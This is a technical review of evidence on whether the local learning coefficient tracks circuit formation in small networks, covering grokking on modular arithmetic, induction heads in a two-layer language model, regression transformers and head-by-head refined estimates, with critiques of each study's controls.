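In their appendix, Cullen and colleagues varied the prime, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay, and reported that the estimate still tracked generalization. They also measured how severe the grokking was by averaging the gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. They scored runs that ended below 95% validation accuracy as zero. For example, a network that memorizes immediately, stays near 0% accuracy on unseen pairs for a fifth of training and then generalizes all at once has a severity of about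 0.2.

Higher learning rates made grokking less severe at several levels of weight decay. They also lowered the peak of the LLC estimate. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate steers training away from complex solutions, so the network spends less time memorizing, but they present this as an interpretation that the theory does not prove.

Both trends have simpler explanations. The severity score counts epochs, so a network that followed the same path twice as fast would have half the score. Lau and colleagues also found that higher learning rates lowered LLC estimates in image classifiers, where grokking was not involved. The learning-rate sweep therefore doesn't show that a lower peak leads to a shorter delay.

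The weight-decay sweep could provide stronger evidence, because weaker weight decay is known to delay grokking. If the decline in the LLC is connected to generalization, weaker weight decay should delay that decline by about as much. Cullen and colleagues plot the curves for several levels of weight decay but don't measure how closely the two delays match.

### Sampling where the loss still slopes

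Panickssery and Vaintrob had already followed the estimate through training in 2023. Their checkpoints were not minima, so an ordinary chain would tend to slide towards lower loss. To prevent this, they computed the gradient at the start of each chain and allowed only moves at right angles to it.

Restricting the chain to directions at right angles to the gradient works if the loss is a quadratic bowl. Around a checkpoint on the side of the bowl, the excess loss is the sum of a linear term and a quadratic term. The restriction removes the linear term, so the checkpoint becomes the lowest point the chain can reach. It also removes one constrained direction, which lowers the LLC by 1/2, but this hardly matters in a network with thousands of weights. A real network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, though, and the restriction doesn't stop a chain from escaping along them.

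Panickssery and Vaintrob also adjusted the temperature. They report that the estimates closely followed the validation loss and were similar from run to run. However, the estimates were much more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates for fully trained networks were, and there is no theoretical value to compare them with.

A commenter on their write-up could not find the transition in the learning-coefficient curve. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then dropped sharply, but the estimated coefficient had no obvious turning point there. It did start to climb more steeply, which the commenter thought the falling training loss could explain. These networks generalized early, when the training loss had only just settled, so it is hard to tell whether the steeper climb came from generalization or from the falling training loss.

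A later demonstration notebook based on the same experiment shows a clearer match. In a simple grokking network, the estimate closely follows the test loss during training, although in a similar run the total size of the weights did too.

### Before and after in 168 runs

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with Panickssery and Vaintrob's architecture, using p = 53 and 40% of the pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. He estimated the LLC of each of these 168 once after memorization and once after generalization, with 500 SGLD steps, a step size of 0.003 and γ = 5. He plotted the distribution of the changes in LLC, then used them to test whether the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy, a law he also tested on toy models of superposition.

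The fitted line sloped downwards, which he counts as support for the law, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in the delay. The direction of the slope isn't clear support either, because he writes the delay as proportional to exp(β ΔF), which gives an upward slope if the inverse temperature β is positive.

Even a strong relationship might not have involved the LLC, because free energy also includes the training loss. With about 1,124 training pairs, log n is 7.0, so a drop of only 0.01 in the training loss lowers the free energy by about 11, as much as a drop of 1.6 in the LLC.

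Lakkapragada estimated the LLC only in runs that grokked, although the other 332 runs could have served as controls, so the experiment can't show whether the LLC changes just as much in networks that memorize and never generalize. It also can't show when the change happened, because each run has only two estimates.

### A smooth curve next to a sharp one

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compared the LLC with another measure of complexity in a network learning addition modulo 53. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down a layer's activity into separate features, and calculated each feature's share p of the total activity. The effective number of features is

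F = exp(−Σ p log p)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6.

The LLC estimate rose early and then declined smoothly for the rest of training. The feature count dropped sharply at epoch 60, just as the network generalized. The two measures correlated at 0.91, which Bereska and colleagues take as evidence that the feature count measures complexity.

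That correlation is weak evidence, since both curves decline over the same training run. Their difference in shape is more informative. In this run, it would have been hard to tell from the LLC curve alone when the network generalized. The feature count doesn't show when the circuit formed either, because it covers all features, including those used for memorizing. Its sharp drop could be when the network discarded those features.

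*Developmental stages in multi problem grokking*, an informal project, trained one network on addition and multiplication together and tested each operation separately. The two operations showed separate grokking behavior, depending on their shares of the training data. The design is clever because two transitions at different times in one run should produce two changes in the LLC. With 65% addition, the LLC estimate rose quickly as the network overfitted, then declined as it generalized on both operations. The project reports only one decline, and the curve is rough, so the result doesn't show whether each operation had its own decline.

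### Dating the circuit itself

All of these experiments compare the LLC with performance on unseen data. That performance can improve long after a circuit starts to form. In the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered, the circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped.

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public release of two complete training runs, shows this gap for each frequency. In one run, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. It memorized those pairs by epoch 136 and passed 90% accuracy on the rest at epoch 10,017. The finished network places the numbers around a circle for each of four frequencies. In the table, a circle counts as formed once over 90% of the activity in its plane oscillates at the right frequency.

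| Frequency | Clean circle from epoch | Share of the embedding's variance at epoch 1,000 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,100 | 4.7% | 20.2% |
| 21 | 8,400 | 2.8% | 27.2% |
| 44 | 9,600 | 2.2% | 27.1% |
| 26 | 10,300 | 2.4% | 17.3% |

The first circle was clean almost 6,000 epochs before the network generalized, and the last was clean only after it had. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports similar results over five seeds. A measure of how well the network's representation matched the Fourier pattern was 0.115 at the start, about 0.25 by the end of memorization and about 0.62 before generalization, which came at step 14,260 on average.

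*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports an apparently conflicting result. In a network trained on addition modulo 197, accuracy with only the key frequencies and accuracy without them both closely tracked test accuracy. This is probably because the paper measured accuracy rather than loss. A growing circuit can steadily raise the correct answer's score, but accuracy changes only once that score exceeds all the others. Nanda and colleagues used loss, which also reflects the smaller improvements.

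A network may not yet use its features well even when they are good enough for generalization. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested this in the 20 networks whose features kept improving while the training loss stayed nearly flat. At each saved step, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs, and left the network unchanged. In every run, update 6,500 was the first saved step at which the new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs. The networks' own output layers reached that accuracy between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

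Test accuracy can also rise too early to show when the circuit formed. In He and colleagues' networks, it reached about 70% during memorization because the architecture treats a + b and b + a alike. A network that had memorized 3 + 8 could therefore answer 8 + 3 without having learned to add.

### The same features without the delay

If the LLC responds to the circuit, it should also change in networks that learn the circuit without grokking. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced such networks by changing only the scale of the initial weights. Networks with large initial weights memorized first and grokked later, while those with small ones learned steadily.

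Both groups learned the same kind of features. Manning-Coe and colleagues used a concentration measure that is about 0.5 when a neuron responds to the sine and cosine of a single frequency. It averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others. In the grokking runs, it improved throughout the plateau before generalization, and in both groups it kept improving long after accuracy and loss had leveled off.

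These networks could help distinguish between two explanations for the decline in the LLC. If the decline comes from the circuit, it should appear in both groups as their features form. If it comes from discarding a memorized solution, it should be much weaker in networks that never relied on memorization. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared LLC estimates only across trained networks, so they didn't run this test.

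They did find that a trained network's LLC was unrelated to how many of its weights they could set to zero without losing accuracy. This counts somewhat against claim (c), because networks with the same kind of features differed greatly in how efficiently they stored them, and the LLC didn't reflect that difference. But setting a weight to zero can be a large change, and the LLC describes very small ones, so the two measures could disagree even if both were accurate.

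### When the decline begins

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come close to combining the two measurements in *Grokking*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that its embedding became concentrated in a few frequencies between steps 1,000 and 10,000. But they studied the learning coefficient in a separate model, built so that they could calculate it exactly. The table shows what each study measured besides performance on unseen data.

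| Study | LLC | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues | throughout training | none |
| Panickssery and Vaintrob | throughout training | number of circuits in trained networks |
| Lakkapragada | before and after generalization | none |
| Bereska and colleagues | throughout training | number of features of any kind |
| Zhang and colleagues | in a substitute model | concentration in a few frequencies |
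| Manning-Coe and colleagues | in trained networks | concentration in a few frequencies |
| Nanda and colleagues | none | restricted and excluded loss |
| 575-lab | none | a circle for each frequency |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | none | share of activity that depends on a + b |

None of these studies followed both the LLC and the Fourier circuit through training in the same network, so any answer about their order has to combine results from different networks.

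In Nanda and colleagues' network, the estimate should start falling around epoch 1,400, early in the plateau, if the circuit's formation causes the decline, and around epoch 9,400 if the removal of the memorized solution does. In the second case, it should keep falling after the network has generalized. Cullen and colleagues' average curve looks more like the second case. It rises for part of the plateau, peaks shortly before the network generalizes and keeps falling after the accuracies have leveled off. If their networks develop as Nanda and colleagues' did, much of the circuit forms while the estimate is still rising, and the decline mainly marks when the memorized solution is removed.

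This conclusion is tentative, because an estimate also rises when a checkpoint gets closer to a minimum. The theory doesn't settle the order either. On Panickssery and Vaintrob's account of redundant circuits, the LLC could fall as soon as the new circuit can fit the training data on its own, even if the memorized solution is still there.

The usual estimator is also unsuitable for some grokking networks. During Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's flat window, the training loss stays near 1.5, even though more confidence in the correct answers would lower it. These checkpoints are far from a minimum, so the usual estimate would probably be too low or even negative.

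### Controls that memorize and a run to sample

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, found a way to prevent grokking that would make a good negative control. They trained a small transformer on half of all pairs modulo 97, and it grokked when the half was chosen at random. They then kept mirrored pairs, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, on the same side of the split. With the same architecture, training settings and number of examples, the network memorized its half but did not generalize in any of ten runs.

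This seems to be because mirrored pairs carry much of the same information. A random half of the data includes at least one member of about 3,490 of the 4,656 sets of mirrored pairs, whereas the new split includes both members of 2,328 sets and neither member of the rest.

If the LLC estimate also rose and fell in these networks, its decline could not be a reliable sign of generalization. Varying the split allows a finer test, because grokking gradually returned as Tian and colleagues reduced the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%. If generalization causes the decline, the decline should return along with grokking. The circuit measure needs the same control, because a few frequencies stood out weakly even in the networks that never generalized.

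For a positive test, a researcher could run the sampler on 575-lab's modulo-113 run, which has 400 public checkpoints and known dates for four circles. After epoch 15,000, the embedding changes only by noise, so an LLC estimate that responds only to the circuit should be stable for the remaining 25,000 epochs. The circuit dates and the LLC estimates would have to come from the same run, because in an earlier run with an identical configuration, seed and data split, the network learned five frequencies instead of four.

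## Testing on the formation of induction heads

A language model learns many things at once, so its LLC could change for many reasons while induction heads form. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC of a small language model throughout training and found that it changed direction around when the heads began to form. However, they first used the LLC curve to divide training into stages, then looked for what had happened in each.

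### The model and the measurements

The model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP layers and 3,355,016 weights. It has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and mostly used every tenth one. The learning rate was constant, so a learning-rate schedule can't explain changes in the LLC.

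They estimated the LLC with several independent SGLD chains per checkpoint. To save computation, they averaged the batch losses that each chain had already calculated, instead of measuring the loss on all the data after every move. They dated the model's development with measures that don't use the loss landscape:

- The bigram score compares the model's predictions with how often each token follows each other token in the training data. It is lowest when the model relies on the current token alone.
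- The n-gram score covers 1,000 common sequences of each length n. It divides the model's average loss at position n in ordinary text by its loss on the last token of these sequences, so a general improvement in prediction doesn't raise it.
- Ablating the positional embedding, which encodes where each token is in the text, shows whether the model uses word order.
- Attention scores date the previous-token heads and induction heads, and the in-context learning score dates their effect on predictions.

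| Stage | Steps | LLC estimate | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rises | the model learns bigrams, or pairs of successive tokens |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | it learns longer common sequences and starts using positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | two first-layer heads start attending to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | two second-layer heads become induction heads; in-context learning improves |
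| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | rises | training converges |

The change at step 900 is clear in several measures. The bigram score reaches its minimum, the n-gram scores start to improve, and ablating the positional embedding begins to raise the loss, whereas before it made almost no difference. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary makes the bigram stage more prominent, because individual bigrams are rarer when the vocabulary is larger.

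The induction circuit is harder to date. Near the beginning of LM2, the second-layer heads that later become induction heads start reading from what first-layer heads write, more than 5,000 steps before the previous-token heads appear. Depending on the measure, the circuit could have started forming at about step 900, 6,500 or 8,500, and each of these is a stage boundary. Having several possible dates to match makes the test hard for the LLC to fail.

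### How the boundaries were drawn

Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero. When the LLC rises in two successive stages, the slope may not reach zero between them. In that case, they accepted a point where the slope was at a local minimum and below a chosen tolerance. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the tolerance, the amount of smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the use of a logarithmic scale.

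The boundaries on either side of LM3 are more reliable because the LLC changes direction there. They don't depend on the tolerance, and changing the time scale can't move a point of zero slope on a given curve. The boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 each separate two rises, so they require a tolerance. The LLC curve therefore marks the start of induction-head formation more reliably than the end.

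Matches are easier to find when researchers look for changes after drawing the boundaries. If an event counts as a match when it falls within 20% of a boundary's step number, the four boundaries cover about 24% of the run, so an event at a random step has about a one-in-four chance of matching. A researcher who tried seven unrelated measures would expect one or two matches by luck.

Hoogland and colleagues argue for starting with the LLC on the grounds that it can reveal stages nobody knew to look for. A bigram score is useful only to someone who already suspects that the model learns bigrams. That ability is a good reason to use the LLC for exploration, but it doesn't make the comparison an independent test.

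The evidence from the heads is still stronger than that from measures invented for this model. Olsson and colleagues had defined the attention score for induction heads and studied in-context learning in 2022, so nobody designed these measures to fit this LLC curve. The order in which the parts appeared is less informative because it follows from what each part depends on. A model can't learn most longer sequences without some information about positions, and an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head.

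The first version of the preprint had a second method for finding stages, based only on the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the outputs on a fixed set of texts throughout training, reduced them to three dimensions, and looked for turning points in the path. They found two, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The second turning point was associated with strong predictions on repeated patterns, which induction heads produce.

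That agreement is useful because the output method uses neither the LLC nor attention scores. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that a random walk can also produce smooth turning points when reduced to a few dimensions, so they counted only turning points that appeared in every pair of dimensions. They left the method out of the journal version and developed it in a separate study of regression.

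### The fall during LM3

The LLC falls while the induction circuit's previous-token heads start to form and rises while its induction heads do. Someone who looked for new structure only where the LLC rises would therefore miss the previous-token heads. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads might explain the fall, but they don't test this.

The loss falls steadily without clear plateaus, so the rises in the estimate may only mean that the model is getting closer to a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues find it surprising that the estimator works away from a minimum, and they acknowledge that the theory doesn't justify this use. They speculate that the model may be at something like a minimum for part of the data, though not for all of it. The estimate's fall in LM3 is harder to attribute to approaching a minimum.

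The fall in the LLC estimate may not come from the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model with 3,091,336 weights and an otherwise similar architecture. It cannot form the two-layer circuit, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, yet its LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900. A noticeable bump in the loss followed, as in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the cause closely, but the same pattern can evidently occur without the circuit.

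The one-layer model also learned bigrams, began to use positions and improved on longer sequences at step 900, as the two-layer model did. Until then, the LLC had been rising in the two-layer model but had been falling for 500 steps in the one-layer model. Similar changes in behavior can therefore follow opposite changes in the LLC, even in models trained on the same kind of text.

This model could be a better control for the later stages. If its LLC also fell from step 6,500 to 8,500 and then rose, the match in the two-layer model would probably be unrelated to induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues focus their comparison on early training, where the two models develop similarly, so they do not answer this question.

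### Transformers that learn regression

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis on transformers that learn to solve regression problems. Each problem has four hidden coefficients. The model sees up to eight examples, each with four input numbers and an output. The output is the sum of each input times its coefficient, plus noise. The coefficients change with every problem, so the model has to work them out from the examples to predict the next output.

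These transformers have two layers, four heads per layer, MLP layers and 51,717 weights. Hoogland and colleagues trained them for 500,000 steps on fresh problems and estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints, using ten chains per checkpoint. Individual chains varied a lot, but repeating the whole estimate with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 4.2, averaged over training.

| Stage | Steps | LLC estimate | Main changes |
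|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | rises | the model learns to predict zero, the best guess without examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | rises | it learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | falls | it gets worse on unusually large inputs; normalization weights near the output go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | falls | the loss of normalization weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | rises | training converges |

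The first two stages match clear changes in behavior. At the end of LR1 the model's predictions are close to zero, and during LR2 its accuracy improves as it sees more examples. The model's strategies are easier to identify than the parts of the network that implement them, so this tests the measurement against known behavior more than against a known circuit.

The falls in the LLC match the structural changes only loosely. The embeddings start to lose dimensions and the normalization weights start to shrink before step 40,000, while the LLC is still rising. The first normalization weights reach zero only between steps 80,000 and 126,000. Hoogland and colleagues explain that weights must reach exactly zero to lower the true LLC in this way, although an estimator may treat very small weights as zero.

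The learning rate is another possible explanation. In these runs it rose linearly for the first 250,000 steps and then fell. It was therefore rising during all of LR3 and about two-thirds of LR4, when the LLC fell, and falling during LR5, when the LLC rose. This fits the effect Lau and colleagues found in image classifiers. The schedule can't explain everything, because the LLC rose along with the learning rate in the first two stages. A run with a constant learning rate would help to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the vanishing weights.

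The number of stages is also uncertain. When Hoogland and colleagues relaxed the tolerance, they found four more possible boundaries, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which would turn the five stages into nine. The output method gave turning points at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The second and third are fairly close to boundaries of the original five stages, but the last falls in the middle of LR4.

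Hoogland and colleagues trained regression models from five random seeds and found that the stages came in the same order each time, though their timing varied slightly. This makes it unlikely that the stages come from noise in a single run. However, all the runs shared a learning-rate schedule, which could produce the same order. For the language model, the detailed timing of when the heads form comes from one seed.

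The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), reflects some of this uncertainty. It calls the findings "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked, whereas in an earlier title degeneracy "drives" development.

### A strategy that appears and fades

Carroll and colleagues studied regression transformers that switch from one known strategy to another. They limited the training problems to M different sets of coefficients, which they call tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a model on an unlimited supply of tasks. The models could approximate either of two strategies:

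- The specialized strategy remembers the M tasks. It gives each one a weight according to how well it explains the examples, then averages them.
- Ridge regression fits new coefficients to the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero, so it also works on tasks that weren't in training.

For example, suppose each task has a single coefficient, training includes only the coefficients 1 and −1, and the model is given one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.8. At the noise level Carroll and colleagues used, the specialized strategy estimates the coefficient as almost exactly 1. Ridge regression estimates 0.8/1.125, or about 0.71. The specialized estimate is better if the task came from the training set, but ridge is closer if the true coefficient is 0.8.

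The models switched from ridge regression to the specialized strategy when trained on 16 to 128 tasks. Carroll and colleagues detected the switch from the loss on new tasks, which fell and then rose again. With fewer tasks, the models mostly went straight to the specialized strategy, and with 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

They explain the switch with the free-energy formula. As M grows, the specialized solution, which remembers every task, should become more complex, while its advantage in accuracy over ridge shrinks. Suppose ridge has a loss 0.001 higher than the specialized solution and an LLC 20 lower. A Bayesian learner would then prefer ridge until it had seen about 248,000 data points. If the loss difference halved and the LLC difference doubled, the switch would come at about 1.1 million. This could explain why ridge lasts longer with more tasks, if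 SGD makes a similar tradeoff.

This account predicts that the specialized solution has a lower LLC than ridge when M is small, and a higher one once M is large enough for ridge to appear temporarily. The estimates could have contradicted this, but Carroll and colleagues found that they rose with M and crossed the ridge level near the predicted point. They identified the temporary ridge stage from behavior, so the test avoids the main problem with drawing boundaries from the LLC curve.

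However, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only in fully trained models, so they didn't test whether it changed during the switch. A direct test would estimate the LLC throughout a training run with, say, 64 tasks. The estimate should be near the ridge level when the loss on new tasks is lowest, and then rise.

Two results also fit the account poorly. First, above M = 32, the LLC of the specialized models stopped rising, although remembering more tasks should require a more complex solution. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may not have fully learned the specialized strategy. Second, a Bayesian learner with enough data should eventually leave ridge for any finite number of tasks, but the models with 362 or more never did. Limited capacity, too little training, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning might explain this.

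Carroll and colleagues add that a tradeoff in which lower loss makes up for higher complexity doesn't explain transitions that reduce complexity. Their explanation therefore doesn't extend directly to LM3, LR3 or LR4, where the LLC fell. They think the smaller terms that the free-energy formula omits might account for such transitions.

### Sixteen heads and one number

The LLC of the whole language model couldn't have identified the heads in the induction circuit, even if it had changed exactly when the circuit formed. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the previous-token heads were heads 2 and 5 in the first layer, and the induction heads were heads 7 and 8 in the second. Swapping the weights of heads 1 and 2 in the first layer wouldn't change the network's outputs, because the model adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer. The loss landscape around the new weights would have the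 same shape, so the LLC would be the same, but head 1 would attend to the previous token and head 2 would not.

Changes in different parts of the network can also cancel. For example, the LLC could fall during LM3 because the previous-token heads became simpler, or because they became more complex while the embedding became simpler by a larger amount. Changes elsewhere could easily mask a change in one head, because each head has about 33,000 weights, or 1% of the total, while the tables that convert tokens to and from the network's internal representation contain 76%.

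## Testing head by head with refined coefficients

Wang and colleagues estimated a separate refined LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, so they could check whether the heads in the induction circuit stood out from the others.

### Refining by weights and by data

The weight-refined LLC freezes every weight outside a chosen component, such as one attention head, and applies the volume law to the weights that remain free. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two. If V is the set of free weights and q′ is the dataset, the definition is

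λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

where vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ is within ε of the checkpoint's loss. As with the ordinary LLC, this is the number of extra bits needed when the tolerance halves.

Weight refinement requires changing the sampler to keep only the part of each SGLD step that lies within V, so the frozen weights stay at their trained values. Data refinement requires computing both the gradients and the average loss on data from q′. Wang and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 200 and four chains of 200 draws. For 16 heads, that makes 12,800 SGLD steps per checkpoint, about a quarter of the 50,000 steps used to train the model.

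Refined LLCs don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. The loss (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2, and freezing either weight still leaves an LLC of 1/2, so the refined values add up to 1. The loss u²v² also has an LLC of 1/2 at the origin, but freezing either weight at zero makes the loss constant, so both refined values are 0. Two heads that can fully replace each other would behave like this second example. A low refined LLC can therefore mean that a head has a backup. Backups can also make it misleading to ablate heads one at a time.

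The settings also affect the estimate. Here t = nβ/γ is only 0.15, so by the quadratic formula a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.47 to the estimate, one with curvature 10 adds 0.30 and one with curvature 1 adds 0.07. A head's estimate therefore depends on how steep its constrained directions are, as well as how many it has.

### Typing the heads by behavior

To classify the heads without the LLC, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. They then checked which kind of pattern each token completed and whether the head was attending to the right place. They number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

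| Type | What the head does | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | attends to the token before | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Current-token | attends to the current token | 0:5 | none |
| Induction | continues repeated patterns | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram | predicts memorized patterns | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, with or without gaps, such as "prevent … from". The multigram type is a leftover category, and some of its heads are specialized. For example, head 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks, which account for 98% of its most affected tokens. Head 1:3 handles pairs such as "neither … nor", and head 1:0 handles prices and phrases such as "years ago".

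This classification is a reasonable standard for testing the LLC because it depends on which tokens suffer, not on how much the loss rises.

### Clustering the curves

Wang and colleagues then used K-means to group the heads by their refined LLC curves. K-means places each curve in the group whose average is closest to it. They treated the two layers separately and described each head by two curves over training, one on general text and one on code.

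The groups matched the behavioral types exactly, with three groups in the first layer and two in the second. Dividing the heads at random into groups of the same sizes would have had a 1 in 168 chance of producing a match in the first layer and a 1 in 28 chance in the second.

However, Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the results, and the choice of algorithm also affected the groupings. With three groups in the first layer, two of the four algorithms they tried put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split up the multigram heads. With two groups in the second layer, one algorithm put heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads. With three groups, all four algorithms separated the induction heads from the rest.

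A better test is whether the groups carry over to new training runs. Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture from three more random seeds and assigned the new heads to the groups from the original run. They used a version of K-means that compares the shapes of curves and ignores their height. The table compares their assignments with the heads' types.

| New run | Second-layer heads in the right group | First-layer heads in the right group |
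|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Seed 3 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Seed 4 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The induction heads stood out in every run, even the two with only one induction head. This is good evidence that induction heads have a characteristic curve in this architecture. The first layer was less consistent. In the seed 3 run, four multigram heads ended up in the current-token group.

The new runs also weaken the evidence from the whole-model LLC. In the original run, this LLC fell during stage LM3, while the previous-token heads formed. In some of the new runs it never fell, so they had no LM3, but every run still developed at least one previous-token head and one induction head. The induction circuit can therefore form without a fall in the whole-model LLC. The estimates for multigram heads were more regular and began to fall after LM2 in every run.

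Even within the original run, the timing of the fall is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues measured the whole model on other datasets, the fall flattened out on some and moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to steps 5,500–8,000 on others. They suspect the cause was a small change in the sampler, which raised nβ from 23 to 30.

### Why heads that memorize have higher estimates

At the end of training, the induction heads had lower LLC estimates than the second-layer multigram heads, which memorize many token patterns. An induction head only has to encode one rule that applies to any pair of tokens, while a multigram head has to store separate information for each pattern it predicts. If each pattern constrains a few more directions in the head's weights, the LLC should rise with the number of patterns. Panickssery and Vaintrob similarly found that networks that memorized a random table had higher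 estimates than networks that had learned to add.

Wang and colleagues tested this by counting the distinct patterns among each head's 1,000 most affected tokens. Among the multigram heads, the count explained 78% of the variation in the final estimates in the first layer and 81% in the second. This supports claim (c), that the LLC reflects complexity, but each correlation rests on only five or six heads. The count also covers only each head's most important predictions, and Wang and colleagues identified some patterns from a list they had compiled by hand.

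The heads' history fits the same explanation. At step 8,500, the future induction heads were still helping to predict ordinary multigrams, and they took on their final role later. If they dropped memorized patterns in the process, their LLC should have fallen. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports a related result in another small transformer, where the whole model's LLC fell as its heads specialized.

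Alternatively, the estimates may mostly reflect how much the model depends on each head. At t = 0.15, a head whose weights have a stronger effect on the loss gets a higher estimate even if it has no more constrained directions than other heads. Wang and colleagues also found that ranking heads by the damage from one kind of ablation gave nearly the same order. Repeating the estimates at larger values of t would help separate complexity from importance.

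### A prediction about code

Code often repeats variable names and syntax, but contains few of the phrases common in news or ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that induction heads would have higher estimates on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, than on general text, and that heads that memorize phrases uncommon in code would have lower estimates on it. Both predictions were correct.

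The test also distinguished heads 1:6 and 1:7. At the end of training, their estimates were nearly equal on general text, but on code the estimate for 1:6 was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. They then ablated each head and found that the predictions most harmed by removing 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those most harmed by removing 1:7.

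This is stronger evidence than the clustering, because the LLC estimates suggested a difference between the heads and a separate method then found it. The comparison is also fairer than most across datasets, since it used the same code for both heads. Its weak point is the ablation check, which relied on reading examples. Counting how many of each head's affected tokens were punctuation would have shown how large the difference was.

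Data refinement adds a problem because the model's weights are probably not at a minimum for code. They were close to a minimum, at best, even for the text it trained on. If the loss on code still slopes at those weights, the estimate will be too low. This could explain part of the fall in the coefficients of the multigram heads, but not the rise in those of the induction heads.

### Two induction heads, two dates

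The estimates on code also suggested that the two induction heads formed at different times. The curve for 1:7 steepened and peaked several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6.

Wang and colleagues checked the order with the in-context learning score. They ablated one induction head to follow the other's contribution. With 1:7 ablated, the score improved at about the time the LLC curve for 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 ablated, it improved around the peak for 1:7. When they let the weights of both heads vary together, the joint LLC estimate peaked as the intact model's score stopped improving.

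This is the most direct single-head test of claim (a), that the LLC changes when a circuit forms. A trend shared by the whole network could not easily produce a different date for each head. However, with only two heads, the LLC had a 50% chance of giving the right order by luck. Most of the evidence therefore comes from how closely the dates match, which Wang and colleagues do not measure. They also don't appear to have decided beforehand whether a peak or a change of slope should count as the date. In these curves, a peak seems to mark the end of a head's formation, so a researcher who waited for one would notice the head late.

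### From curves to a new circuit

In the tests on induction heads, researchers knew the circuit and checked whether the LLC responded. Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for a circuit that nobody had described in this model.

A two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until about LM3, so if multigram heads in different layers begin to work together, they should do so then. To look for signs of this, the researchers used a trained one-layer model as a reference and replaced the usual loss with the divergence between its predictions and those of the two-layer model. The resulting estimate is meant to measure how much information a head holds about the simple patterns that a one-layer model can predict.

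During LM3, this estimate began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and rise for the second-layer ones. That was surprising, because ablation showed that the first-layer heads were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads were giving up simple patterns and starting to pass information to the second layer. They checked this in three ways:

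- **Ablation.** At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mostly affected the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". At the end of training, it affected closing brackets, as ablating 1:5 did. Some patterns also moved between layers. For example, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" at step 8,500, but 1:0 had taken this over by the end.
- **Path patching.** This method changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the network alone. Wang and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded what 1:5 then produced, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. On nested brackets, where the model has to close a quotation mark before the parenthesis around it, the loss rose from about the time they had predicted. On brackets without nesting, the procedure did some harm during LM4 but had little effect by the end.
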